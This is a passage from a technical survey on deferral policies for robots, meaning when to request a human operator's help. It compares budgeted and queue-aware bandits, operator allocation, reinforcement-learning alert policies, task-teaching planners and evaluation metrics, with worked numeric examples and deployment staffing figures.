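The factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, adjusts the penalty for requesting an operator. After a decision that uses more than B/T, the average the budget allows, γ rises, and after one that uses less, it falls. In the door example B/T is 0.2, so one request raises the penalty by about as much as four episodes without a request lower it.

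The published settings would work badly for such a short run. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a request can never gain more than 1, but the penalty for a request starts at 2.5 and drops to about 1.65 after the first update. It then falls so slowly that it would take almost 90 episodes without a request to reach 1. After an initial phase of random choices, a robot with accurate estimates would therefore use hardly any of its 20 requests. With 50,000 decisions and a budget of 8,000, as in one of Reid and colleagues' simulations, the penalty would reach 1 after about 4,000 decisions, or 8% of the run.

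Reid and colleagues' guarantee also assumes a large budget. They prove that regret over T episodes grows at roughly the square root of T if the number of requests allowed, B, is greater than √d × T^(3/4), where d is the number of features in the context. For 100 episodes and one feature, that is about 32 requests. A robot that may ask in a fifth of its episodes would meet the condition after 625 episodes with one feature, 10,000 with four, and about 680,000 with the door robot's 33. They say the condition indicates orders of magnitude, not exact limits, but a designer with a few hundred episodes can't rely on the guarantee.

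The algorithm was tested on recorded human decisions. In one data set, 396 people had each solved ten puzzles about packing valuable items into a limited space. A simple program did about as well as the people on average but was good at different puzzles. With no limit on the budget, the algorithm chose between the people and the program well enough to beat either alone. Its regret was substantially higher when the budget was tight, partly because it then had fewer human answers to learn from.

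In another data set, people classified distorted images, and the budget for asking them was measured in the time they took. Many people took much longer than the median, and the algorithm couldn't predict this from its context. The algorithm did significantly worse when the budget was tightest and the image model was weak. Robot operators' sessions may vary similarly, which would make a budget in minutes harder to manage than one in requests.

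In all these tests, the algorithm was given data on how the model would have done even when the person made the decision. The door robot doesn't get this information when it defers. Reid and colleagues' guarantee also covers one-sided feedback, but their main results don't show how well the algorithm performs with it.

### Requests that wait in a queue

A budget limits the total number of requests but not their timing. If ten robots ask at once, nine have to wait, even if the operator has been idle all morning.

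Saketos and colleagues designed a deferral rule that accounts for the queue, for a language model that passes uncertain answers to human experts. Their system defers only if the expected loss from a wrong answer is greater than the *marginal cost* of adding an item to the queue. This cost is the price of the review plus the expected increase in future costs from the longer queue, including the effect on questions that haven't arrived yet.

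A simplified version for robots shows how the price depends on the queue. Time passes in rounds, and an operator finishes a job in half of them. A waiting robot costs 0.2 per round, the intervention cost is 1 and the failure cost is 5. A separate crew collects robots that fail. If b robots are already waiting and no others will ask, one more request adds

(b + 1)/0.5 − 1 = 2b + 1

rounds of waiting in total, because the queue is one robot longer until the operator has cleared it.

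| Robots already waiting | Added rounds of waiting | Marginal cost | Asks if its chance is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.2 | 76% |
| 2 | 5 | 2.0 | 60% |
| 5 | 11 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 10 | 21 | 5.2 | Never |

With a fixed penalty for asking, the robot would ask below 80% in every row. Later requests would also wait longer, which would raise the marginal penalty further. Saketos and colleagues account for these later requests by working backwards from the end of the run, which requires knowing how often questions arrive and how fast the experts work. They also show that the system can estimate these rates during operation and that their worst-case guarantee still holds.

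The queue also slows learning, because the system finds out whether the model was right only after an expert has reviewed the answer. In tests on medical questions, accounting for the queue lowered regret when the experts fell behind. It made no difference when they finished each review before the next question arrived, so a fleet whose operators are nearly always free can ignore the queue.

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, use a simpler rule that doesn't require a forecast. They model a social platform where software decides whether to keep or remove each post and whether to send it to a human reviewer. The software estimates the expected loss from handling a post alone, and sends the post for review if this loss, multiplied by a weight, is greater than the number of similar posts already waiting. With a weight of 1, a post with an expected loss of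 6 would go to a reviewer only if fewer than six similar posts were waiting. Unlike the fixed thresholds that platforms typically use, this threshold rises automatically as the queue grows, whether because more posts arrive or because reviewers go home.

Lykouris and Weng also found that the software doesn't learn enough from optimism alone. An optimistic rule sends a post for review if the review might prevent a large loss on that post, without accounting for how the reviewer's verdict could improve later decisions. They therefore added a second queue for posts whose verdicts would be especially informative. Reviewers see these posts first, but the queue holds only one at a time to limit how much of their time goes to learning.

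### What changes when the waiting job is a robot

The main idea from content review and language models, that a request should carry a higher penalty when others are waiting, also applies to robots. But a waiting robot may block a corridor, which does far more harm than a question waiting in a queue. The door robot also gets no feedback on whether it was right when it defers, whereas a review provides this for software.

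A robot that fails may also create more work for the operators, whereas a wrong answer from the language model doesn't go back to the experts. Rigter and colleagues set the human time at 1 unit for driving the door robot and 5 for recovering it. If the same people do both jobs, a long queue makes their time more valuable by the same proportion for each, so the break-even probability of success stays at 80%. A robot with a 70% chance of success that goes ahead alone to spare a busy operator adds an average of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 units of work, compared with 1 if it asks.

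The thresholds in the table above fall so steeply because a separate crew recovers the robots. If the operators recover the robots themselves, robots should act without asking more often in busy periods only to the extent that recovery can wait for a quieter time or that failures have other consequences, such as a late delivery. It may be better to give the robot another option, such as parking somewhere safe or doing a different job first.

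### Which robot should get help

So far each robot has decided whether to ask for help, but someone, or some software, also has to decide which robot an operator helps first. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a *restless bandit*. Each robot is an arm, and choosing an arm means sending an operator to that robot. The bandit is "restless" because a robot's situation can change even without an operator's help. For example, a delivery robot may reach its next waypoint or get stuck in a pothole.

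Finding the best allocation for the whole fleet quickly becomes impractical, because the number of possible combinations of robot situations grows exponentially with the number of robots. Dahiya and colleagues instead use the *Whittle index*, which can be calculated for each robot separately. A robot's index is the hypothetical penalty, applied at every step in which it has an operator, that would make having an operator and going without equally good. The software sends the available operators to the robots with the highest positive indices.

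For a stuck robot with one task left, the index has a simple form if the operator's time has no other cost. Suppose costs a minute later count for 1% less, the robot costs c per minute, and an operator has a chance p of getting it to its goal in each minute. The index is then

c × p × 0.99/0.01.

Robot A costs 4 per minute and the operator has a 0.1 chance of finishing with it each minute, so its index is 39.6. Robot B costs 2 per minute, but the operator's chance is 0.5, so its index is 99. The operator should therefore help B first, even though A costs more per minute. Ignoring the discount, helping B takes 2 minutes on average and helping A takes 10. Helping B first costs 2 × 2 + 12 × 4 = 52, while helping A first costs 10 × 4 + 12 × 2 = 64.

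The method requires *indexability*, which means that as the fee rises, the set of situations in which the robot should go without help can only grow. Dahiya and colleagues derive conditions for indexability that designers can check separately for each robot. The conditions always hold if an operator can drive the robot onward from a fault without resetting it. If the operator has to reset the robot first, the conditions can fail when faults are very common or resets rarely work.

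In simulations small enough to calculate the best policy (up to four robots and two operators), the index policy's cost was at most about 13% higher than the best policy's. With larger fleets, it did better than every other method tested. The worst method sent operators to stuck robots, choosing at random when there were more stuck robots than operators. The index policy can also send a spare operator to a robot that is still moving, before it gets stuck.

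Dahiya and colleagues assume that the chances of success and failure are known, so their method does no exploration or learning. To use it with a real fleet, someone would first have to estimate how well each type of robot does at each type of place, with and without help. The method also treats all operators as identical, whereas the astronauts in McGuire and colleagues' simulation differ from one another.

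### When help also teaches the fleet

An operator who drives a robot can both finish a job and provide a demonstration. If all the robots share one controller, a demonstration to one may help them all. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies how to allocate operators in this situation.

Their software gives every robot a priority score and sends each free operator to the robot with the highest score. A robot with a score of zero gets no help even if someone is free. An operator who takes over stays for a minimum time to avoid constantly switching between robots. The researchers' own version of the score puts stuck robots first, then robots whose controller is uncertain, and then robots at risk of getting stuck.

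At the beginning, the method leaves stuck robots where they are and has the operators demonstrate the task on a smaller number of working robots, which a method based only on immediate costs would not do. An unskilled robot would probably soon get stuck again, so freeing it achieves little, while demonstrations improve the controller for the whole fleet.

Hoque and colleagues tested this with 100 simulated robots and 10 trained programs standing in for human supervisors. They measured the fleet's reward relative to the human time used, which they called *return on human effort*. Their method scored up to 8.8 times as high as the alternatives and completed more tasks in all three environments. But it needed more resets on a difficult task in which a robot hand turned a cube. Hoque and colleagues suspect that resetting the hands only gave them more chances to drop the cube.

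Return on human effort, which is total reward divided by one plus human time, can be misleading on its own. If each completed task earns a reward of 1, a fleet that completes 1,000 tasks with 20 units of human time scores 1,000/21, or about 48, while a fleet that completes only 100 tasks with no help scores 100. Designers should also look at the number of completed tasks.

The team also ran a trial with four real robot arms, which pushed blocks while two people helped remotely. The method again came first, but by a small margin. One likely reason for the small margin is that people sometimes choose arbitrarily between equally good movements. The controller then becomes uncertain which one to copy, even though either would work and it doesn't need help.

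### Asking before the answer is needed

Robots can also reduce waiting by asking early. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study software agents that share one person and sometimes lack information. An agent can search for the information, ask the person, or work on other parts of its task. It can also withdraw its question if it finds the answer first.

An agent with other work to do may do better by asking sooner, because the person can answer while it works. The same could apply to a robot that sees a half-closed door at the far end of a corridor. It could ask straight away rather than waiting until it reaches the door, then keep driving and cancel the request if somebody opens the door.

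Wang and colleagues also prove that no policy based only on each agent's own situation is optimal, because the best question to answer next depends on which others are waiting. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks delay each other. Suppose two questions each take one period to answer, and the penalty for each period of waiting is 3 for one task and 1 for the other. If each task had the person to itself, the total penalty would be 3 + 1 = 4. If they share the person, who answers the more urgent question first, the less urgent task waits two periods and the total is 3 + 2 × 1 = 5, so sharing adds 1.

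On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the method's average cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible and 18% to 31% lower than under three common rules for when to ask. These results assume that the software is given the probability that each search will succeed and how often the person is available, both of which a robot fleet would have to learn.

### Staffing in deployed fleets

The most specific staffing figures come from driverless taxis. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent. The agents answer questions that the cars send, and the driving software can reject their advice. They don't drive the cars or watch them continuously.

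Waymo also reports more than 400,000 rides and four million miles a week. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, or less than 1.8 minutes per ride. This is an upper limit on the average help per ride, since it includes idle time and the team that deals with collisions and emergency services. It doesn't show how often the cars request help. If all 3,000 cars were on the road and each sent a one-minute request every hour, the agents would be busy for 43 minutes of every hour. If each car sent a request every 40 minutes, the agents would have more work than they could do.

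*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven companies questioned refused to say how often remote staff help their vehicles. The companies were Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the trucking company says only that the frequency varies, and it gives no ratio of staff to trucks. May Mobility replied that its rates change constantly and could mislead people who compared them with other companies' figures.

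According to Aurora's letter, if nobody answers, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. A fallback like this makes a long queue less dangerous, but the stopped truck still loses time and may need someone to get it moving again.

New California rules may make some of these costs visible. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes requirements to report system failures, immobilised vehicles and miles driven. Analysts could use this data to calculate how often vehicles get stuck per mile, but not how often remote staff prevent this.

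Warehouse robots also call for remote help. Hoque and colleagues name Amazon, Nimble and Plus One as companies that use it, but give no staffing ratios or request rates.

Neither the Senate report nor the statements from Waymo and Aurora document a deployed fleet that uses a bandit to decide when to ask for help. Waymo says its software starts the requests but doesn't explain how the software decides to do so. Researchers have so far tested the budget and queue methods on simulated or recorded cases, and Fleet-DAgger's largest real trial used four robot arms.

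## When one decision affects the next

When robots share an operator, one robot's request makes another robot wait. A single robot's earlier decisions can also affect its later ones. If it delays asking for help, it may get more stuck, and if it sends alert after alert, its operator may tire or stop answering. A demonstration today may reduce the help it needs tomorrow.

A contextual bandit doesn't model how one decision affects the next. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) say in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that the bandit model often fits experiments that make one decision about each of many people, but is unlikely to fit a system that makes many decisions about the same person. By that standard, the model probably doesn't fit a robot that calls the same operator all day.

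### Cheaper now, dearer overall

Suppose a robot exploring a tunnel starts to slip in mud. It can call the operator, who needs one minute to steer it onto firm ground, or it can carry on for a minute and then decide again. Carrying on wastes robot time worth 0.2 minutes of the operator's time. The robot is equally likely to pull itself free or dig in, and if it digs in, the operator needs four minutes to get it out.

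| First decision | Cost in the first minute | Expected later cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.2 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 2.2 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A bandit that scores each decision by its cost in that minute carries on, because the expected cost of carrying on is 0.2 and the cost of asking is 1. More experience only makes its estimate of 0.2 more precise. Its regret, as bandit theory defines it, is zero, because it always picks the arm with the lowest immediate cost. Yet its total cost is more than twice that of a robot that asks straight away.

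A sequential method also counts what follows. Let V be the expected cost from the next decision onwards, if the robot chooses well from then on. Asking is better when

(cost of asking now) − (cost of carrying on now) < V(after carrying on) − V(after asking).

This comparison comes from the Bellman equation, the standard formula for valuing a decision together with its consequences. Here the left side is 0.8 and the right side is 2, so the robot should ask. In a bandit the right side is always zero. With these costs, asking is better whenever the chance of digging in is above 20%.

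A designer could keep the bandit and count the whole loss from the rescue against the decision that led to it. Carrying on would then have an average loss of 2.2, and the bandit would learn to ask. This works if the consequences come soon and clearly result from one decision, but it is much harder if twenty small decisions led up to the rescue.

In *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021) built a rule that compares deferring now with deferring one step later, allowing for further deferrals in both cases. They first tested it on an artificial problem with eight states, where one state carried a penalty of 5 and the others earned 1. In three of the earlier states, the software tended to choose actions that led towards the penalty state. The full rule deferred in the earlier states, whereas a one-step version, which considered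 only immediate rewards, deferred only after reaching the penalty state. With each version at its best setting, the full rule scored 8.0 and deferred in 51% of steps. The one-step version deferred in every step and scored 5.6, about the same as the expert alone.

The benefit of looking ahead depended on how long the consequences took to appear. In a test on HIV treatment records, the full rule scored 14.8 and the one-step version scored 9.7. In a diabetes simulator, where treatments take effect quickly, they scored 36.9 and 36.8.

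### A robot that learned when to call

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, by Yanran Jiang and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, applies a sequential method to a robot that explores unfamiliar places. A remote operator can help by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to. At each time step, the robot either carries on or sends an alert.

The policy uses a recent history of the robot's speed, changes in position, explored area and time since the last alert, along with maps of nearby obstacles. It needs the history because a robot that has just paused and one that has been stuck for a minute can look the same at a single moment. The policy cannot observe some relevant facts, such as the operator's skill and whether intervening would help.

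A neural network summarizes this history and uses the summary to estimate the long-run value of carrying on and of asking for help, the progress the robot would make alone, and the progress that would follow an intervention. Only the long-run values determine whether the robot sends an alert. Training the network to make the other two predictions pushes it to keep information about the robot's abilities and the operator's usefulness in its summary.

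The network learns the long-run values from

value of a choice ≈ next n rewards + estimated value of the situation after n steps,

with later rewards counting for less. If a delay in asking usually leads to a long period without progress, carrying on gets a low value even though it costs nothing at first.

A step earns 1 if the explored area grew and −1 if it didn't. If the operator responds to an alert and the area then grows by Δ square metres, the reward is

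1 + 10/(1 + e^(−Δ)).

If the operator responds and the area doesn't grow, the reward is −1. When nobody answers an alert, the reward is −1 if the robot makes progress anyway and 1 if it stays stuck.

These rewards favour asking for help. Any progress after an intervention earns more than 6, while a step of unaided progress earns 1, and the robot loses no reward for using the operator's time. The robot could therefore earn a high reward for help it didn't need. Jiang and colleagues checked separately whether help made a difference by replaying 40 randomly chosen situations with and without it. The robot explored an average of 7.7 square metres more with help.

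Jiang and colleagues trained the policy by *offline reinforcement learning*, which learns only from recordings, without letting the robot try anything new. The recordings came from 134 simulated missions, which they cut into more than 99,000 sequences of 100 time steps. With this approach, the network may overrate a choice that the recordings rarely contain, and no new experience will correct it. To counter this, they used conservative Q-learning, which penalises high values for such choices. They also simulated interventions to get more varied examples of help, using models of novice and expert operators fitted to data from 27 people.

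### Results in simulation and with a real robot

In simulation, Jiang and colleagues compared the policy with three others on new maps, in 50 runs with expert-like help and 50 with novice-like help. The first, a threshold rule, sent an alert when the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. The second, a score rule, used the network's predictions of progress with and without help, but not its long-run values. The third, LinUCB, was trained on the same recordings with the same rewards and observable features.

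| Policy | Area with expert help (m²) | Area with novice help (m²) | Area per alert, expert (m²) | Area per alert, novice (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule | 199.0 | 189.7 | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| Score rule | 218.6 | 205.4 | 14.6 | 10.8 |
| LinUCB | 224.3 | 205.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 |
| Reinforcement learning without the two extra predictions | 220.2 | 198.6 | 17.4 | 14.8 |
| Full policy | 232.0 | 217.0 | 21.1 | 16.7 |

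The full policy explored 3% more area than LinUCB with expert help and 5% more with novice help. Both differences were statistically significant. It also recovered faster after alerts, taking 29 seconds compared with LinUCB's 39 with expert help, and 41 compared with 57 with novice help. LinUCB still achieved about three-quarters of the full policy's gain in area over the threshold rule with expert help, and about 60% with novice help.

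The physical trial used Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, in an outdoor area. Twenty people, mostly novices, each supervised it for three ten-minute sessions in random order: one with no alerts, one with threshold alerts and one with alerts from the learned policy. While supervising, they also had to check whether the robot had correctly labelled objects in its photographs.

| Measure | No alerts | Threshold rule | Learned policy |
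|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Recovery time (seconds) | – | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned policy explored 14% more than the threshold rule with 37% fewer alerts. The differences in recovery time and trust in the robot were not statistically significant. Workload was highest without alerts, probably because people had to keep watching the robot while they checked photographs. Participants said that alerts reminded them to go back to the robot.

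A penalty that treats every alert as a burden would therefore have been wrong for these operators. But even the learned policy sent about one alert a minute, and the ten-minute sessions were too short to show how people would respond after six hours. The policy also had little chance to learn about fatigue, because its reward ignored workload and operators in the simulated evaluation always responded at once. There is better evidence that the policy learned to tell when a robot is getting stuck than that it learned to detect operator fatigue.

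### What the comparison with LinUCB leaves open

Jiang and colleagues froze both LinUCB's parameters and their own policy after training, so neither learned during the test runs. This makes the comparison even in that respect, but learning from new results is the main reason to use a bandit. Freezing also makes LinUCB's uncertainty bonus pointless, because the robot may keep choosing an uncertain arm without learning anything. An online LinUCB might have adapted to a new operator or new terrain, though it might also have made serious mistakes while doing so.

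The trial with the real robot didn't include LinUCB either. In that trial, the learned policy beat a fixed threshold, but nobody knows how a bandit would have done.

The simulation doesn't isolate the benefit of looking ahead either. LinUCB is linear, while the full policy is a deep network that also learned from two extra predictions. Without those predictions, the reinforcement learning policy explored slightly less than LinUCB with both kinds of help, though it explored more per alert. LinUCB could also learn part of the delayed effect, because the reward for an alert depended on progress after the intervention.

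A cleaner test would train the same network twice, once unchanged and once with a *discount factor* of zero. The discount factor is the weight on each later step relative to the one before, so at zero the network would learn from only the immediate reward, as a bandit does. Any difference between the two would then come from planning ahead.

### A bandit that remembers recent requests

Full reinforcement learning takes a lot of data. In *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) chose a bandit for Oralytics, a phone app that encourages people to brush their teeth. They expected each message to affect how people responded to later ones. But each user would provide only 140 decisions, and brushing times were very noisy, so they judged that estimates of these delayed effects would be too unreliable to improve the app's choices.

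A designer can include recent history in the context. Suppose an operator answers 90% of alerts when rested and 60% after five alerts in a row. A bandit that counts recent alerts can learn that the operator is less likely to answer the sixth. It still won't withhold the fifth, because it doesn't account for how that alert will affect the operator's later responses. The feeding robot's workload model has a similar limit, since it tracks past questions but doesn't predict how a new one will affect later ones.

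*An Actor-Critic Contextual Bandit Algorithm for Personalized Mobile Health Interventions* (2017) describes the same weakness in a simulated app that suggests physical activity. The bandit ignores that each suggestion makes the user more disengaged at the next decision. The larger this effect, the less often the app should send suggestions to users who are already disengaged.

The remedy is to add the expected later harm to the intervention cost, leaving the bandit itself unchanged. If one more request makes the operator 10 percentage points less likely to answer the next one, and an answer is worth 3, the expected later harm is 0.3. The door robot's intervention cost then rises from 1 to 1.3, and its break-even probability falls from 0.80 to 0.74.

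In *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) subtracted such a penalty from the brushing score for the Oralytics app. The app keeps a weighted average of how often it sent messages over the last 14 decisions, or one week. Sending another message incurs one penalty if this average is above 0.8, and a second if the average is above 0.5 and the user already brushes well. In every simulated setting, the version with no penalties led to the worst brushing.

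The test favoured the penalties, however, because the simulated users became less responsive under exactly the conditions that triggered the penalties. The result therefore shows that penalties help if the designer knows what causes the fatigue. A designer who guesses the wrong cause could make the robot ask for help too rarely.

*Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) uses a small model to calculate how much sending a suggestion now reduces later rewards. Its app, which suggests physical activity, tracks a "dosage" of past suggestions and assumes that a new suggestion affects later rewards only by changing the dosage. It also assumes that suggestions don't affect the rest of the context, so it doesn't have to learn those effects. A robot could make the same assumptions if its requests tire the operator but don't affect which doors it encounters.

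### Acting, delegating or teaching

Teaching has the opposite effect, raising the immediate cost and lowering later ones. The door robot's bandit got demonstrations as a by-product of deferring and tracked the robot's progress with a sliding window, but it did not plan lessons. If teaching takes longer than doing the job, a bandit that compares immediate costs may never choose to teach the robot.

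Vats, Kroemer and Likhachev (2022), in *Synergistic Scheduling of Learning and Allocation of Tasks in Human-Robot Teams*, studied this choice for a robot that knows its list of tasks in advance, such as a factory robot that gets the day's orders in the morning. For each task, the robot can act alone, delegate the task to a person, or ask the person to teach it a new skill while completing the task. The expected costs are

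act: cost of a robot attempt + (chance of failure × failure cost)

delegate: cost of the person's work

teach: cost of teaching.

In the experiments, the penalties were 10 for an attempt, 100 for a failure, 100 for delegating and 200 for teaching. If the robot can't yet do a certain kind of task, it could delegate all such tasks, or learn on the first one and do the rest alone.

| Similar tasks left | Delegate all | Teach, if the skill always works | Teach, if the skill works 60% of the time |
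|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 200 | 210 | 250 |
| 3 | 300 | 220 | 300 |
| 4 | 400 | 230 | 350 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 290 | 650 |

With only two similar tasks left, teaching the robot a skill raises the total cost even if the skill always works. Teaching lowers the total cost when at least three tasks remain if the skill always works, and when at least four remain if it works 60% of the time. At a 20% success rate, each attempt has an average cost of 90, only 10 less than delegating, so teaching lowers the total cost only when there are at least 12 similar tasks.

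A rule based only on the current task would choose between 100 for delegating, 110 for an attempt that is sure to fail and 200 for teaching. It would always delegate, even with ten tasks left, and the total would be 1,000 instead of 290.

Real task lists are harder to plan for because a skill may transfer to some tasks and not others. With three options for each of 20 tasks, there are about 3.5 billion possible plans. Vats and colleagues wrote the problem as a mixed integer program, a standard type of optimisation problem with some yes-or-no variables, and existing software found the best plan in under a second. They also trained a network to predict whether a skill learned on one task would work on another, so the planner could estimate the value of teaching a skill before anyone taught it.

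Simplified simulations were enough to train this predictor for a real robot that stacked Lego parts. The simulation ignored physics and calculated only where the robot would have to tap each part to press it down. In the real trial, each method received ten sets of ten tasks, and the planner had the lowest total cost. A rule that could only act or delegate never learned anything and delegated every task. Another rule, similar to the door robot's, compared the immediate costs of trying and learning, and never asked for a demonstration because a failure had a lower cost. A third asked for a demonstration whenever its confidence was low, so it incurred the cost of demonstrations it hardly used.

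In a simulated block-insertion task, the planner's advantage was smaller when the robot started with more skills. After lessons on eight randomly chosen tasks, the robot could do most of the work itself, and the rule that only acted or delegated did as well as the planner. Planning the robot's lessons is most useful while it still has a lot to learn and enough work left to apply what it learns.

### When the person's preferences also matter

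A robot may know how to pick up a mug but not which bin its user wants it in. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents COIL, which adds asking about preferences to the robot's options of acting, delegating and learning.

COIL treats the task list as a *facility location* problem, in which a company chooses which warehouses to open to serve all its customers at the lowest total cost. Each task is a customer. Teaching a skill is like opening a warehouse that can serve many similar customers, while delegating is like opening one for a single customer. Fast approximate methods exist for such problems, and COIL's plans were close to the best possible even for long lists.

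With COIL, the robot asks about a preference only if the answer is likely to improve the plan by more than the cost of asking. For example, it doesn't ask where a mug should go if a person will handle the mug anyway. COIL also updates its estimate of whether teaching will succeed. In one simulation, where a mug was too wide for the robot's gripper, COIL assigned the mugs to the person after a failed lesson. Adapting this way reduced total costs by 16% when teaching had a high cost.

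The teaching cost had a large effect on COIL's plans. In a simulated sorting task with 15 objects per run, delegating an object had a cost of 80, a robot attempt 10 and a preference question 20. When teaching a skill had a cost of 50, teaching the robot to handle an object that appeared only once, asking the preference question and having the robot attempt the task came to 80, the same as delegating the object. All the methods had the same average total cost in this setting. When the teaching cost was 200, teaching a skill lowered the total cost only if at least four objects of the same kind appeared. COIL then taught an average of 0.4 skills per run for a total cost of 1,158, while a method that asked whenever it was unsure taught 6.9 skills for a total of 1,661.

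On a real conveyor belt with 20 objects per run, COIL's average cost over four runs was 870, compared with 1,075 for the 2022 planner with added preference questions. COIL asked an average of 1.5 questions per run, and the other planner asked 14. Each question cost 20, so asking fewer questions saved COIL 250, more than the total gap of 205. In a fifth run, the robot failed to learn to handle a white mug. COIL switched to delegating the mugs, while the other planner kept requesting lessons. The costs were calculated from assigned prices, and a pretrained program gave the demonstrations, so the trial doesn't measure how much time a real teacher would save.

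COIL requires a list of upcoming tasks and a good estimate of which ones are similar, and it assumes that preferences stay the same. A robot without a task list can't use it directly, but a forecast may be enough for the basic decision. In the Lego example, a manager who expects ten more parts of one shape doesn't need the exact number to see that a lesson is worthwhile.

### Which method to use

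A bandit makes the wrong choice only if the later effects of a decision outweigh the immediate difference between the options. A designer can check this before building anything more complicated. In situations where acting alone and deferring are both safe, the robot chooses between them at random for a while. The designer then compares how stuck the robot gets, how often the operator answers and how well the robot performs over the next several decisions after each choice.

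Suppose this shows that asking saves an average of 0.1 in later costs. With the door robot's costs, the break-even probability rises from 0.80 to 0.82. The bandit makes the wrong choice only when the robot's chance of success lies between those two values, and loses at most 0.1 each time. If asking saves 2, the bandit is wrong whenever the robot's chance of success is above 0.8, because asking saves more than it costs.

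If the later effects are large, the designer next needs to find out how they arise. If a count of recent requests explains most of a drop in the operator's response rate, a bandit with history and a penalty can handle it. A robot that sinks deeper into mud over many decisions needs a sequential method. If the main effect is that the robot gains skills, and the designer knows which tasks are coming, a planner like COIL is a better fit.

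| Method | When it fits | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | The choice has little effect on later contexts or costs | The context, choice and result of each episode, usually for hundreds of episodes |
| Bandit with history and a penalty | The later effect depends on a few things the robot can count, such as recent requests | The same, plus the time of each request, the operator's response, and periods with many and few requests |
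| Reinforcement learning | Each choice changes the robot's situation over several steps | Unbroken recordings of whole missions, with both choices in similar situations, or a realistic simulator |
| Planning over a task list | The choice changes the robot's skills, and the tasks are known | The list, the price of each option, and a way to predict which tasks a new skill will cover |

Even the second method can need more data than designers expect. They would need about 200 requests at a slow pace and 200 at a fast one to detect reliably that frequent requests lower an operator's response rate from 90% to 80%. A robot that asks ten times a day would take 40 days to make those 400 requests.

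If reinforcement learning fits the problem but data are scarce, the designer can lower the discount factor so that the method looks only a short way ahead. A factor of 0.5 corresponds to a horizon of about two decisions, and 0.9 to about ten. Gazi and colleagues explain that a smaller factor makes the estimates less noisy but biases the choices towards short-term results. Two decisions would be enough for the robot in the mud, but an operator's fatigue may take dozens of requests to appear.

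## Testing a deferral policy against simpler rules

A contextual bandit may suit the deferral problem and still perform no better than a simple handwritten rule. Comparing the two requires several measures, because a policy can improve almost any one of them while making another worse.

*Task success* is the share of episodes in which the task is completed, whether by the robot or the operator. The *intervention rate* is the share in which the robot calls the operator. *Cost per completed task* is the total cost of requests and failures divided by the number of completed episodes. A *missed request* is a failure by the robot working alone that the operator would have prevented, and an *unnecessary request* is a call in an episode that the robot would have completed alone. Operators have to report their own workload.

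Suppose a robot meets 100 doors. It passes 95% of the 60 easy ones and 40% of the 40 hard ones, and the operator never fails. The table gives the expected results with the door robot's penalties of 1 for a request and 5 for a failure.

| Policy | Completed | Requests | Solo success | Missed requests | Unnecessary requests | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 73 | 0 | 73% | 27 | 0 | 1.85 |
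| Always ask | 100 | 100 | – | 0 | 73 | 1.00 |
| Ask at 40 random doors | 84 | 40 | 73% | 16 | 29 | 1.44 |
| Ask at all but ten easy doors | 99.5 | 90 | 95% | 0.5 | 63.5 | 0.93 |
| Ask at the 40 hard doors | 97 | 40 | 95% | 3 | 16 | 0.57 |

A designer who looked only at solo success would rate the last two policies equally, though one makes more than twice as many calls as the other. Never asking produces no unnecessary requests, and always asking produces no missed ones. Zero unnecessary requests is the wrong target, since even the best policy makes 16 of them. Asking was still right at each of those doors, because the robot's 40% chance of success was far below the break-even probability of 80%.

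A rule can prevent unsafe movements by stopping a robot so often that the robot becomes useless. *BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that stops a simulated robot arm when its chosen movement looks unsafe. The arm typically acted on 78% of decisions with a 5% limit on unsafe movements, but on none with a 1% limit.

The measured failure rate also depends on how failure is defined. When Singh and colleagues counted any force above 50 newtons as unsafe, 45% of movements were violations, but expert demonstrations exceeded the same limit in 92% of the butter-handling tasks. When they based each task's limit on the forces experts used, the violation rate fell to 8.6%.

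Including a penalty for each help request in the evaluation can show drawbacks that success rates miss. In *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025), a benchmark for risky robot tasks, the option of calling for help lowered one model's average cost per episode from 10,100 to 5,800 but raised another's from 10,200 to 10,750. Evaluations also need to ask operators about their workload, because counting requests doesn't measure it. In the exploration-robot trial, people reported the highest workload when the robot sent no alerts.

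### The rules a bandit has to beat

Always asking and never asking need no data, and either can be hard to beat. Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, studied a classifier that recognises what a person is doing, so that a robot can act on its answer or defer. They suggest choosing the confidence threshold that minimises

average cost = c_f × (error rate when acting) × (share acted on) + c_d × (share deferred).

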